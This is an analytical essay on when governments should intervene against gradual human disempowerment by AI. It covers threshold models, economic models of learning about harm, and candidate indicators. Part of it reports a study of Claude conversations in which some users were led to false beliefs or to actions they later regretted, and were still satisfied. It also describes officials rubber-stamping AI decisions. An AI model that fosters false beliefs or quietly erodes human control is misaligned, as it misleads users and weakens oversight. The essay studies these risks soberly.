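Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition. People may still have the legal right to take the decisions back, other systems or officials to replace the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from delegation to permanent loss needs its own evidence. For a government deciding when to act, q should therefore measure the loss of these means of correction. A rise in the number of automated decisions affects q only if it weakens them.

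Two models from 2026, one about skills and the other about institutions, are attempts to show how people might lose the practical ability to take decisions back even if they keep the formal power to do so.

### A model of lost skills

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model a population that can either practise a skill or delegate it to AI. Human capability, H, and the share of tasks delegated, D, both run from 0 to 1. Capability changes over time according to:

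dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn more easily if they already have some skill. The second term is forgetting, which happens at a speed set by β and increases with delegation. The small number ε, normally 0.01, allows people who have lost the skill to relearn it very slowly. In a separate equation, delegation grows when AI is more capable than people, and grows faster when others are delegating too. As skill declines, people have more reason to delegate, and delegation reduces their skill further.

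In simulations with 100 people, human capability declines mildly at first as AI improves, then abruptly. It stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80 on the model's scale, but falls to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and about 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues place the critical threshold near 0.85, and between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary their assumptions. In the equations alone, full human skill is a stable state for any AI capability below 1. The earlier collapse appears only in the simulations, where random variation pushes people into dependence one after another.

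Recovery is far slower than decline. Park and colleagues claim that a society that had delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it. This result depends largely on the choice of ε, because people with almost no skill learn almost nothing. When they raise ε to 0.25, recovery becomes 2.8 times as fast. Training programmes, apprenticeships and written records would have the same effect, so the model also supports keeping them.

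The forgetting rates have some basis in data. One study that Park and colleagues use followed 19 experienced doctors who had AI assistance during colonoscopies for 12 weeks. When the doctors worked without it again, their rate of finding precancerous growths was 21% lower. But such a decline would also occur if there were no threshold. Park and colleagues concede this and describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

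Their attempt to place present-day AI on the scale raises a further doubt. They put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 0.86, based on its scores on four professional and academic tests. On that reading, AI passed the threshold more than three years ago. They treat such scores as upper bounds, since tests may overstate what a system can do in practice. Even if the scores were accurate, passing the threshold would only start a decline, and a government would still need to know how long it had left.

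### A model of lost institutional capacity

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) does offer dates. Policy myopia is the tendency to attend to visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. Sahoo imagines governments that delegate decisions to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work. Crises use up money and experts, so officials delegate more to save time, and their ability to question the AI's recommendations declines from lack of use. Once that ability falls below a certain level, rebuilding it would take more investment than any institution would choose to make.

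In the model, capacity shrinks each year by two percentages, one that depends on how much is delegated and another for disuse. Sahoo runs the model with three sets of rates.

| Annual loss under full delegation | Annual loss from disuse | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

Sahoo treats the middle row as the baseline and is reassured that a threshold appears in every row. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the equation for capacity includes losses but no rebuilding, so capacity must eventually fall below any threshold if the losses continue. The rates determine when that happens, and they come from studies of rather different things, such as outsourced manufacturing, privatised prisons and skills that individuals stopped practising. Sahoo also checks the idea against the US federal budget, where spending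 classified as preventive fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024 and did not recover with the economy. That decline is consistent with eroding capacity, but it did not result from delegating decisions to AI.

The spread of dates is more informative for the timing decision than any single date. After waiting ten years, a government would still be well short of the threshold in two of the rows but might already have passed it in the third. The same model can therefore support a q near zero or a very high one, depending on rates that no one has measured for governments using AI. Nobody has observed this threshold or the one that Park and colleagues propose.

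### Resistance and differences between countries

Neither model includes organised resistance. Jedlička argues that the history of technology is full of such resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 demanded, among other things, protection against AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

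If people resist while they still have votes, skills and bargaining power, q is lower than the threshold models imply. But the historical cases aren't entirely reassuring, since the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Jedlička also expects companies, workers and service firms whose income depends on AI to form a group on the other side. They would raise q by defending automation against attempts to reverse it. Jedlička allows that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades.

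Differences between countries are a separate reason for doubt. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that could become global and permanent, whereas Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different institutions. The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese state controls deployment closely, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules. A country that kept human officials in charge could later share its expertise with one that didn't, and show that the alternative works. This makes a worldwide lock-in less likely, but a particular government could still lose control of its own institutions.

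Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, so the critique gives no value for q. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them. The critique does show that the threshold models leave out forces that could raise or lower q, and that the models' dates are not forecasts.

### How reversible a policy is

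The recoverable share of a policy's cost, f, affects the result as much as q does and is somewhat easier to study. In a recent EU case, the first of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

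So legislators were able to postpone a central part of a large body of AI law less than a week before it was due to apply. That counts against the fear that early rules are bound to become permanent. But legislators changed these duties before the duties took effect, when no enforcement office yet depended on them, and companies that had prepared for the original date can't recover what they spent. The case also shows that a government can pass a law early and still end up waiting to apply it.

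Other costs continue after a rule is removed. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American medical implants at a time when material suppliers faced possible liability for faulty devices. The prospect of liability was enough to reduce implant patents by about 35%. Removing the risk later could encourage new inventions, but it would not restore the time lost by patients who needed an implant in the intervening years.

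The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a policy against disempowerment is meant to discourage some uses of AI. Only the loss of useful applications that posed no threat to human influence should count against the policy. A rule requiring human review of benefit claims would probably be only partly reversible. After repeal, the government could stop paying the reviewers, but it could not recover the money spent redesigning the claims system or undo the extra weeks that claimants had waited.

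An expiry date would make more of the cost recoverable but might weaken the rule. Pindyck points out that companies put off some of the investments a policy calls for when they think the government may repeal it. This reduces the waste if the policy turns out to be unnecessary. But if the drift is harmful, the government will have adopted the rule early while the companies that matter delayed some of their investments.

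## How evidence arrives: with time, with use, or through research

The running example takes the detection probability s as given and doesn't explain what produces the signs. A society that holds back AI can still learn whether it is dangerous if evidence accumulates with time, but not if only use reveals the harm. Two economic models lead to very different recommendations about AI because they differ on this point. In both, waiting means postponing the adoption of AI rather than an intervention.

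### Evidence that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

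If a disaster is coming, it has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Each year without one therefore makes the technology look safer. With a starting probability μ and a hazard rate λ, the probability that a disaster is still to come after t quiet years is:

μe^(−λt) / [μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ]

This expression does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, but they also defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

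A planner should adopt the new technology in a sector once the extra output is worth the risk of getting stuck. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is:

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, g_N and g_O are the growth rates of N and O, and ρ is the discount rate. The current probability of disaster is μ, the chance that the sector can't switch back is η, and the annual damage as a multiple of the sector's output is h. The left side is what the sector gains today by switching. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster after which the sector can't switch back, including the output it gives up from the old technology and the continuing damage.

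As the quiet years pass, μ falls and N rises relative to O, so more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption is therefore gradual. It also typically starts slowly and then accelerates (a convex path), because expected damage is proportional to μ. A fall in μ from 4% to 2% roughly doubles the damage a planner can tolerate, while a fall from 20% to 18% changes it little. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that learning favours the opposite shape, with adoption slowing over time, if sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology instead of how much damage it could do.

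Their numerical example starts with a 20% probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. The hazard rate is 5% a year, half of the sectors could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4%, and the old technology grows at 2% a year. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

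| Years without a disaster | Probability of disaster | Sectors adopting if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

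Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the surprising conclusion that society should take longer to adopt the better technology. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a faster-growing technology also becomes dangerous faster. Second, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a planner loses relatively little by starting a few years later.

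The 4% discount rate makes the effect very large. In a sector that can't switch back, a net loss that begins at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows at 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%, because it then grows almost as fast as discounting shrinks it. The immediate gain from switching doesn't rise in this way. The 60-year result therefore depends a good deal on a growth rate very close to the discount rate, and it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

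The result also depends on the damage growing as fast as capability and exceeding what the technology produces. In the *Online Appendix*, where the damage stays fixed as the technology improves, faster growth makes earlier adoption better. The same is true in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. For gradual disempowerment, growing damage is plausible up to a point, since more capable AI can replace people in more roles, but the loss can't grow indefinitely because people have a limited amount of influence to lose.

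In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform even if it is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman find that even if the government can't tax each sector according to its risk, it can improve on the unregulated outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

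The assumption about learning is hardest to accept for a slow loss of influence. If agencies don't delegate decisions to AI, ten years without incident provide little evidence of how delegation would affect them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn or might increase the risk, and they leave both possibilities to later research.

### Harm that shows only through use

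Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a technology whose harm appears only when people use it. In each of two periods, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this before the second period equals x, the share adopted in the first. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and contrasts it with what he calls "lab learning", which Acemoglu and Lensman assume, where the chance of discovering harm does not depend on how much people use AI.

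Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and the prior probability of harm, μ, is 0.2. The discount factor, δ, is 0.9, so a gain of 1 in the second period is worth 0.9 today. Full adoption is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 a period on average, so a planner who could never learn anything would adopt fully. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period. Its last row assumes that if there is harm, there is an 80% chance that time alone reveals it.

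| How the planner learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Through use | 1 | 0.69 |
| With time alone | 1 | 0 |

If adoption can be reversed and harm shows only through use, the planner has reason to adopt fully at the start, because adoption is beneficial on average and reveals any harm in time to withdraw the technology. Full adoption has a total expected value of 0.92 over both periods. A planner who adopted nothing in the first period would learn nothing and would expect only 0.18 from adopting in the second.

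When adoption can't be reversed, using AI still produces evidence, but it also reduces what the planner can do with it. The total expected value is:

0.18 + 0.2x + 0.54x − 0.54x²

The 0.2x is the gain in the first period. The 0.54x is what the evidence would be worth if the planner could reverse everything, and the 0.54x² is the part of that value lost because a share x is already permanent. The total is highest when x is about 0.69, which follows from the general formula:

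x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

The formula applies when it gives a value between 0 and 1 and adoption is worthwhile overall. The thresholds in the January 2024 draft contain algebra slips, so these figures come from the payoffs Gans sets out.

If time alone produces the evidence, early adoption no longer helps the planner learn. It would bring in 0.2 in the first period, but there is a 16% chance that the planner will discover harm and be unable to withdraw, for a net loss of 3 in the second period. The expected loss in today's terms is 0.9 × 0.16 × 3, or about 0.43, which exceeds the gain, so the planner should adopt nothing until the evidence is in. This holds as long as the chance of discovering harm exceeds about 37%. Below that, the evidence is too unreliable to be worth waiting for, and the planner should adopt fully.

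Learning through use can also justify adoption when its expected immediate payoff is negative. If the prior probability of harm is 28%, adoption loses an average of 0.12 per period, so a planner who could never learn would adopt nothing. A planner who can learn from use should adopt about 42%, even if that share is permanent, because using it may show that the rest is safe. If adoption can be reversed, full adoption is worth trying at any prior probability of harm up to about 39%.

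According to a summary of Gans's argument in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the case for a pause depends on being able to learn about the harms during it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines learning from use with learning from time to argue for limits that adapt to the evidence. It judges in hindsight that the 2023 open letter's call for a pause in "giant AI experiments" was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued development had taught people a great deal. This argument is reasonable for harms that appear quickly. It is much weaker for a loss of influence that would take decades, since three years without visible damage would be normal whether or not the loss was under way.

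Gans also leaves concentration of power out of the model. He doubts that studying AI, in a laboratory or on the market, would do much to guide policy on concentration of power, which he expects to require broader institutional change. His model shows how the source of evidence changes the answer, but because much of gradual disempowerment concerns who holds power, it doesn't establish that using more AI would reveal this harm.

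### Detection in the running example

The government in the running example waits by letting AI adoption continue, so it can learn both from time and from use. What matters is how likely it is to notice a harmful drift. When detection is certain and the cost of intervening doesn't rise, waiting is the better choice as long as the lock-in probability q is below about 55%. If the detection probability falls to 50%, the expected cost of waiting becomes:

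0.2 × [0.5 × (100q + 12(1 − q)) + 0.5 × 100] = 11.2 + 8.8q

This reaches 12, the cost of acting now, when q is only about 9%. The break-even point falls so far because harm that the government never notices already accounts for 10 of the 12. As long as the cost of intervening doesn't rise and the government does nothing without a sign, the general formula is:

break-even q = 1 − (D − K/p) / [s(D − K)]

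With the example's numbers, the break-even risk of lock-in is roughly 1 − 0.45/s, where s is the probability of detection. It is 43% when detection is 80% likely and 24% when detection is 60% likely. It falls to zero when detection is about 45% likely, and any risk of lock-in then makes acting now the better choice. A government with good monitoring could therefore be right to wait when one with mediocre monitoring should act now, even if AI were equally dangerous in both cases.

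Detecting a harmful drift also takes time. If signs of it appeared at the 5% annual rate that Acemoglu and Lensman assume for disasters, the chance of having seen one would reach 50% after about 14 years. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the total risk of lock-in over those years stayed below 9%.

The source of evidence also affects the cost of acting early. When detection is certain, being able to recover half the cost through repeal lowers the break-even value of q from 55% to 27%, but only if the government can still learn after intervening that the drift was harmless. If it could learn this only from continued use of AI, and the intervention stops that use, the break-even value returns to 55%. Evidence from research, or from other countries that kept using AI, would bring it back down to 27%. A repeal clause is therefore worth much more when the government can still learn while the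 policy is in force.

### Research without wide deployment

Trials are a middle option between full use and no use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In the model, a firm can deploy the technology, wait, or pay for a pilot. A firm that waits can still adopt later, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. It can learn this from a pilot without committing fully.

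*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) applies a similar idea to harm to the public. A developer or regulator can release an AI system to a limited group of users in a beta test, then decide whether to release it to everyone. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting access to learn about risks before wider deployment. When harm is uncertain enough and release can be reversed, the best policy in the paper's model is to require a test and make wider release depend on the result.

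The number of people a test needs depends on the harm. In the version where only a release to the whole population is sure to be informative, a test on a share x of the population is informative with probability x^α, where α is between 0 and 1. A test on 1% of people has a 63% chance of being informative if α is 0.1, but a 10% chance if α is 0.5.

This changes Gans's result considerably. He assumes in effect that α is 1, so a planner who wants a 69% chance of discovering harm has to adopt 69% of the technology. With an α of 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the best level of irreversible adoption falls to about 15%, and the planner has an 83% chance of discovering any harm. If small trials are this informative, a government doesn't need mass adoption to learn about harm.

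Guerreiro and colleagues, by contrast, find no role for testing when release is irreversible, and the regulator either allows the system or forbids it. They represent this case by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no later decision to improve. Gans assumes only that the share already adopted is permanent, so evidence can still protect the rest. This seems closer to the position of a government that has automated some agencies but not others.

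Two of their assumptions make tests look more useful for assessing disempowerment than they probably are. The first is that short-run harm equals long-run harm on average, so a test isn't biased towards good news. The second is that harm to society rises in proportion to the number of users. But a slow loss of influence would do less damage in its early years than later, and it might hardly appear until many institutions had changed together.

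### What research can show about disempowerment

Small trials work best for questions about individuals and single organisations. Researchers could test whether officials who work with AI recommendations for a year still notice the mistakes, and whether they can still decide a claim unaided. The study of doctors whose performance declined after they had used AI in colonoscopies addressed a similar question. An agency could also switch off its claims software for a week and see whether its staff can process claims without it. This drill would help estimate q, because it measures how much of the ability to reverse course remains.

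Trials can't show what happens when most firms and agencies change at the same time. Gans points out that laboratory studies may identify only a technology's direct effects and miss its equilibrium effects, which emerge as people and organisations adjust. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour more broadly once everyone uses it. A short study could also delay something harmless. For example, AI may make schoolwork harder to assess and discourage students at first, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn.

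The central claims of Kulveit and colleagues concern equilibrium effects. A trial in one benefits office can't show whether a state that no longer relies on its citizens' taxes will listen to them less, or whether companies will spend the profits of automation on winning favourable laws. It also can't reproduce the pressure to remove human control, because an office in a trial doesn't fall behind a rival that has already removed it. More small trials would not solve the separate problem of whether any indicator would track such changes in time.

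Gans observes that a government can learn from adoption in other countries, which gives it evidence from real use without the same exposure at home. But each government then has a reason to let others go first, so the world as a whole may experiment too little. Comparisons between countries also work poorly if the effects cross borders. A country that keeps human officials in charge can still come under pressure from foreign companies that don't employ people, so it is imperfect evidence of life without automation.

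Research can therefore raise a government's chance of detecting some kinds of harm much more than others. A value of s based on trials of lost skills should not be used for the loss of political influence. If trials would detect 90% of harmful cases involving lost skills but only 10% of those working through politics, and both kinds are equally likely, the overall detection probability is 50%. In the running example, that returns the break-even value of q to 9%.

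### Slow learning and false reassurance

*Bayesian Learning, Growth, and Pollution* (1999), by David Kelly and Charles Kolstad, models a planner who uses temperature records to learn how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet. Random variation from year to year hides much of the effect, so in the model the planner needs roughly a century to learn it with confidence. Cutting emissions slows the learning further, because a smaller increase in greenhouse gases produces a weaker signal. A government that restricts delegation to AI would face the same trade-off between reducing a risk and learning about it.

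The rate itself doesn't apply to AI. Kelly and Kolstad's planner had a physical quantity to measure and a model that linked it to its cause. There is no agreed measure of human influence over institutions, so learning could be even slower. But AI may change institutions much faster than greenhouse gases change the climate, and a faster change is easier to distinguish from ordinary variation.

More evidence can also make beliefs less accurate. *Negative Learning* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster, 2008) examines cases in which new scientific information moved expert opinion away from the truth. In one case, chemical models revised with better measurements and calculations had lowered the forecasts of ozone loss by the early 1980s. In 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica, which researchers later traced largely to reactions on cloud particles that the models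 had left out.

The government in the running example could make a similar mistake. Suppose it believes it has an 80% chance of detecting a harmful drift, but the true chance is 40% because its indicators cover jobs and productivity but miss political influence. After a period without any sign of drift, it lowers the probability of harm from 20% to about 5% and does nothing. The correct figure is about 13%, which is high enough to justify intervening if the government can still do so at the original cost.

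## Whether a slow loss of influence shows itself in time

A government that waits for signs of a harmful drift needs a measure that changes while there is still time to respond, and that behaves differently when AI takes influence from people than when it only does work for them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a case in which arms inspectors found such a measure. A treaty banned one Russian missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument exists for human influence, so a government has to rely on indirect indicators.

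### Four candidate indicators

| Indicator | What it measures | When it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | How much of national income people receive for their work | After firms have reorganised and pay or jobs have fallen across the economy |
| The state's dependence on taxed work | How much public revenue comes from wages and from what people spend out of them | Later still, because revenue follows wages |
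| Decisions delegated without review | How many decisions take effect without a person examining them | Early, perhaps years before any loss of influence |
| Skill loss when AI is removed | How well people do a task unaided after working with AI | Within weeks for some skills, after decades for others |

Evidence on work is the most plentiful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, reviews it. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on total employment, but others found weaker demand for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In December 2024, 30% of workers in the United States used general-purpose AI, and by the middle of 2025 the figure was 46%, so use can spread widely before total employment changes.

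Labour's share of income has an advantage over separate figures for jobs and pay because it combines the two, which can move in opposite directions. If AI takes over the expert parts of a job, more people can do it, so employment grows and wages fall. If AI takes over the simpler parts, the reverse happens. But labour's share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a few firms gaining market power. It also leaves out politics, since people who earn less might keep control through their votes and well-paid people might lose it.

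The second indicator is closest to the rentier-state argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but a state can depend less on taxed work without neglecting its citizens. Norway, for example, has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy. The government's own policy would also affect the indicator. A token tax raises the share of revenue that comes from AI, so the figures would look worse even if the tax protected people's influence.

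Counting delegated decisions gives an earlier but more ambiguous signal. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, points out that people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important. The count can also miss a real loss of influence. In an experiment with 2,784 participants that Bengio and colleagues describe, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An agency whose officials approve every recommendation can report full human review while the software makes the decisions. Sahoo imagines the same happening in a legislature, with elections continuing while representatives ratify whatever algorithms recommend.

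The post suggests exposing such rubber-stamping by sending reviewers cases they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. One reader replied that this would miss failures caused by an institution's incentives. An official may notice an error but say nothing for fear of liability.

Skill tests can give results quickly. Park and colleagues cite a study in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower on unassisted exams after four 90-minute sessions. In a much longer-term case, 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after careers spent largely on autopilot. Even a clear result needs careful reading. Bengio and colleagues report a decline of about 6% in what appears to be the same colonoscopy study for which Park and colleagues report 21%. The figures agree if the first is in percentage points, since a fall from about 28% to 22% is a relative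 decline of 21%.

People can lose a skill without losing influence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, such a loss matters only if people need the skill to understand their situation, judge what they value or act on it. Tests of experienced staff can miss a loss that does matter, and an agency might not discover it until those staff retire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the basic skills they would need to take over when the AI fails.

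Suppose an agency switches off its software for a week to see whether its staff can cope without it. Staff fail in 90% of the cases where the drift is harmful and in 60% of those where it is harmless. If the probability of harm was 20% before the test, a failure raises it to only 27%, while a pass lowers it to about 6%. A government would therefore learn more from a pass than from a failure, but a pass would be evidence only against the kinds of harm that work through lost skills.

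Some AI researchers have tried to define power directly instead. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares several of these definitions. One, called POWER, averages the best result a person could achieve over many possible goals. It gives a high score to someone who would receive good things whatever they did, even if they controlled nothing. A rich population living on AI income might be in this position. Another, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next, but not whether the person can get what they want. The online post illustrates this with an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons.

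### Evidence from chatbot conversations

Sharma and colleagues made the first large-scale attempt to measure disempowerment in real use of AI. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, hand their moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does afterwards.

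One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a weak test on a four-level scale. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, found in 0.076% of conversations. Each of the other two was found in between 0.01% and 0.1%. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

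Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that seemed contrary to their values, often by sending an AI-written message they later regretted. The study found no case of a user adopting a moral judgement that wasn't their own. But its method could detect this only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so the finding is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Sharma and colleagues treat all these rates as probable lower bounds.

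To look for a trend, they rated more than 500,000 conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the people who give feedback may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic errors, users may complain about them less often, and personal conversations may make up more of the sample.

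User feedback would not have revealed the problem. Users rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, and did the same for those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. They gave lower ratings only for the other kinds of harm, where the signs often included regret. This supports the worry that people may not experience a loss of influence as a loss.

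Sharma and colleagues say much less about institutions, but they suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working without it. If the work people do with AI reflects human values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture could come to do so too. Counting individual conversations can't test this hypothesis, so neither low nor rising rates show whether the state still needs its citizens.

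### Reading silence as safety

In the running example, a government believes it has a 50% chance of detecting a harmful drift. After a period with no sign of one, it lowers its probability of harm from 20% to about 11% and does not intervene. But if the true chance of detection is 10%, perhaps because the indicators track wages and skills while the harm works mainly through politics, the government should lower its probability only to about 18%, and should therefore intervene.

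With no lock-in and no rise in the cost of intervening (q = 0 and m = 1), the government thinks that waiting costs 11.2, but it actually costs 0.2 × (0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 100), or about 18.2. Acting now costs 12 and never acting costs 20, so the mistaken wait is almost as bad as never acting. The extra cost comes entirely from trusting the lack of warning signs. A government that knew how poor its detection was would intervene after a period without warning signs and, in this simple case, lose nothing by having waited.

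Doubt about the indicators is enough to change the decision. If the government thinks its detection probability is either 50% or 10%, it should do nothing after a silent period only if it is at least 89% sure the probability is 50%.

The error grows the longer the indicators show no harm. After three such periods, a government that assumes a 50% chance of detection in each would put the probability of harm at about 3%. If the actual chance of detection is 10%, the probability should still be about 15%. If the indicators can't detect the harm at all, the lack of a signal should never lower the probability.

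*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a familiar example of this false confidence. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster, and the paper argues that this record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Even if every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

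### Statistical warnings before a tipping point

Some systems become less stable before they change abruptly, even while their average still looks normal. Ecologists and climate scientists look for two signs of this, slower recovery from small disturbances and larger fluctuations. Near a tipping point, the forces that return a system to its usual state weaken, so disturbances last longer and accumulate. In the simplest case, where random shocks of constant strength σ hit a system that recovers at a rate λ, the variance of its fluctuations is σ²/(2λ), so halving the recovery rate doubles the variance.

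The model of lost skills by Park and colleagues suggests that a government might watch how quickly delegation to AI falls back after a temporary rise. When people have full skill and delegate almost nothing, a small rise in delegation fades at the rate γ(1 − K), where K is AI capability and γ is how strongly people respond to the gap between the AI's ability and their own. The rate falls from 0.5γ when K is 0.5 to 0.15γ when K is 0.85, so recovery takes more than three times as long. A temporary loss of skill would not give the same warning, because skill recovers at the same speed for any K if people don't delegate more in the meantime. A government could, for example, measure how long an agency takes to resume deciding claims itself after a backlog has made it rely more on software.

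In simulations of the same model, skill collapses when K is near 0.85, before recovery stops completely at K = 1. Recovery would have slowed by then, but a government could not tell from the slowing alone that a collapse was close.

These signals require a system that has a stable state and approaches a tipping point slowly relative to its recovery time. They also require many consistent measurements and shocks that don't themselves grow stronger. Data on AI meet few of these conditions. Capability can jump when a company releases a new model. Even with ten independent annual figures, an estimate of variance has a typical error of almost 50%. A change in reporting, like the one behind NASA's sudden jump in listed AI uses, would look like growing instability. A steady decline might give no warning of this kind. In Sahoo's model, institutional capacity only shrinks, so there is no stable state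 to return to and no recovery that could slow down.

### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the systems' effects on society. Bengio and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench an ineffective or even harmful policy, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

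This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but with more emphasis on speed. Even good evidence may describe systems that people no longer use. Most of the conversations Sharma and colleagues analysed involved one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may behave differently.

The evidence for some risks improves with time. Bengio and colleagues say, for example, that there is now robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media. They are much less confident about structural harm. They call it highly speculative that individual losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold, and they add that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such combined effects. A government that waits for conclusive evidence of this risk may therefore be waiting for something nobody yet knows how to produce. Their assessment doesn't recommend a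 policy, so it leaves open how much evidence should be enough to justify acting.

### How much evidence to require

Many politicians and researchers want strong evidence before governments restrict AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took the narrower position that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

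The best argument for requiring evidence first is that governments can otherwise justify almost anything. The 20% probability and the loss of 100 in the running example are invented, and a large enough invented loss would support any restriction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the risk from highly advanced AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. Requiring evidence also makes a government ask what AI adds to a problem. Wages, for example, can fall for many reasons, and a limit on AI would do nothing about most of them. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to understand AI's marginal risk, compared with existing computer systems, before they depart from existing rules.

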